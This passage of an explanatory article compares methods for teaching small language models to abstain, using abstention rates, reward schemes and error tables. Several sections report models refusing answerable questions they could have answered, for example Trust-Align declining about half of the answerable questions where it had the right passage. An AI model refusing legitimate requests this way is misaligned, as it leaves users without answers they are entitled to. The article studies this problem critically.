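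But this can explain only a small part of the result. For 91.0% of the answerable questions, the five retrieved passages included the one the question was written from. The passage was missing for the other 63 questions. Even if Trust-Align 3B declined all 63, it also declined 332 (52%) of the 637 questions where it had the passage. The same calculation gives 53% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

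Some of those passages may have required an inference that a strict reader would not make. But the models could not have answered many of the questions from memory. The newer Qwen3 4B's accuracy was only 12.3% without the wiki and 60.1% with it. Trust-Align lost most of its correct answers on questions where relying on the documents was the right approach.

Irrelevant passages may be part of the reason. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that when all the retrieved documents were irrelevant, models with about 7 billion parameters often declined questions they could otherwise answer. It reports that R-Tuning made this worse, while fine-tuning on examples with both relevant and irrelevant documents reduced it.

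But a single relevant document can make a large difference. Zhou and colleagues measured the average squared difference between a Llama model's confidence and its correctness, where lower is better. In one English test, with confidence measured by how often repeated answers agreed, this error was 0.127 without documents and 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones. With one relevant document and nine irrelevant ones, it fell to 0.026. Models of this size can evidently make good use of a relevant passage among several irrelevant ones, so Trust-Align's size did not make its frequent abstentions unavoidable.

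A strict instruction can produce similar caution in models with no abstention training. Thakur and colleagues gave six other models one passage per question and told them to answer only from it. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions and 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. The passage was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions, so the instruction justified much of this abstention. When the prompt also allowed the models to use their own knowledge, they declined only 5% to 19% of the answerable questions.

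### How much depends on the prompt

The prompt also accounts for most of Abstain-R1's improvement on DeclineCraft. Abstain-R1 was trained with a particular template, which tells the model to reason first and to say "I don't know" if a question is unanswerable. Thakur and colleagues gave the same template to the original Qwen2.5 3B:

| Model and prompt | Correct abstentions | Answerable questions attempted |
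|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, DeclineCraft's prompt | 35.7% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Abstain-R1's template | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| Abstain-R1 3B, its own template | 87.7% | 73.1% |

The template alone raised correct abstentions by 40 points, and training added another 12. But the template also lowered the share of answerable questions the model attempted by about 22 points, while training lowered it by only another 2.8. If the model using the template had declined extra questions at random, with the same 2.8-point drop, its correct abstentions would have risen by about 1 point instead of 12. Training therefore had a much better trade-off than the template.

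A model may even stop abstaining if the prompt doesn't include an instruction to abstain. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter MiMo with a variant of GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing had a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever a model was more than 10% likely to be right.

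Despite this low threshold, the training sharply reduced errors. In the version that scored only final answers, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 65.9% to 18.8%, while its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2%. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0% and correct ones from 2.7% to 0.7%. Training therefore removed 33 errors on SimpleQA for each correct answer lost, but random abstention would have removed 26.

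Wang and colleagues then tested whether a model would still abstain without being told that it could. In half of the training prompts, they included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When they removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, meaning it never declined to answer them.

The likely reason is the problem the USC researchers had with open-ended mathematics. Without the instruction, the model may have produced almost no abstentions to reinforce, so it learned to abstain only when it saw the instruction. Starting with SFT might avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues don't say which of their two models they tested.

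DeclineCraft recommends putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing directions a developer gives a model. This is easy for a company running its own chatbot, but anyone who downloads a small model can leave the instruction out. R-Tuning's failure on an unfamiliar question format likewise suggests that what a model learns about abstaining can depend on the format of its training prompts.

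### Abstaining without abstention training

If a small model's answers contain signs of whether they are right, a separate program could use those signs to decide which answers to show. Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one that developed R-Tuning, tested this approach in their October 2026 paper on controllable abstention. They call it TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select".

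The first stage uses GRPO to train the model only to answer correctly, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. In the second stage, the model answers every question and a separate method estimates how likely each answer is to be right. As in Che and colleagues' fix, the system hides answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, so users can make it more or less cautious without retraining.

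Zhang and colleagues mainly used two methods to estimate confidence. For semantic entropy, they asked the model the same question several times and treated greater variation in the meaning of its answers as a sign of lower confidence. The other method was a probe of the model's hidden states, like Kazei's.

To compare TAPS with models trained to abstain, they adjusted the threshold so that both answered the same share of questions. At that point, the difference in errors can come only from how well each system answers and which questions it declines. They separate the two with a simple count:

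errors after = errors before − (wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled) − wrong answers withheld.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it corrects 6 of those answers, gets 2 wrong that it had previously got right, and declines 30 questions, 24 of which it had originally got wrong. It now makes 40 − 6 + 2 − 24 = 12 errors in 70 answers, an error rate of 17%. It was right to decline 24 of the 30 questions, or 80%.

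Zhang and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, without giving the models any documents. On average, the original model had got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined wrong. Applying semantic entropy to the original model gave 84.6%, while a cruder measure, the average probability the model gave to the words in its answer, gave 59.5%. TruthRL was no better at choosing what to decline than a good confidence estimate from the model it started with. It made fewer errors because its training had also improved its answers.

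TAPS adds the same kind of improvement through accuracy training. The table shows each system's average error rate on the questions it answered, and all systems in a row answered the same share of questions. UCPO, another reinforcement-learning method for abstention, adjusts its rewards during training.

| Abstention method | Its error rate | Original model with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
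|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward of 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than the original model with a confidence threshold. On Natural Questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B trained with R-Tuning answered 57% of the questions, getting 33% of all questions right and 25% wrong. At the same answer rate, the original model with semantic entropy got 39% right and 18% wrong, and TAPS with a probe got 41% right and 16% wrong.

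The comparison with TruthRL is closer. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards, TAPS with a probe had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons and was 1.5 points better on average. The average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS was about 5 points better. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points worse. TAPS is roughly as good as TruthRL, with the benefit that users can adjust how cautious it is.

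TAPS has drawbacks. Semantic entropy requires generating several answers to each question, which could cancel out much of a small model's speed advantage. A probe takes little compute to run but needs labeled examples and access to the model's hidden states. Accuracy training also weakened some of Llama's own confidence signals, so Zhang and colleagues had to train the probe on the new model. They tested no models below 7 billion parameters, and Kazei's results suggest that probes may work poorly on some smaller models.

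The abstention also depends on a filter outside the model. Someone who downloads only the model trained for accuracy gets an answer to every question, including answers the filter would have withheld. Training the model itself to abstain avoids this, provided the abstention doesn't disappear when the prompt changes.

To apply the same test to DeclineCraft, one would add a confidence threshold to the original Qwen2.5 3B and raise it until the model attempted the same share of answerable questions as Trust-Align (43.6%) or Abstain-R1 (73.1%). Thakur and colleagues' frontier can't replace this test because it compares different models and doesn't show how each could perform if made more cautious. Trust-Align's accuracy on the questions it attempts is so close to the original model's that the original might beat it with even a modest confidence estimate, but Abstain-R1 would be harder to match.
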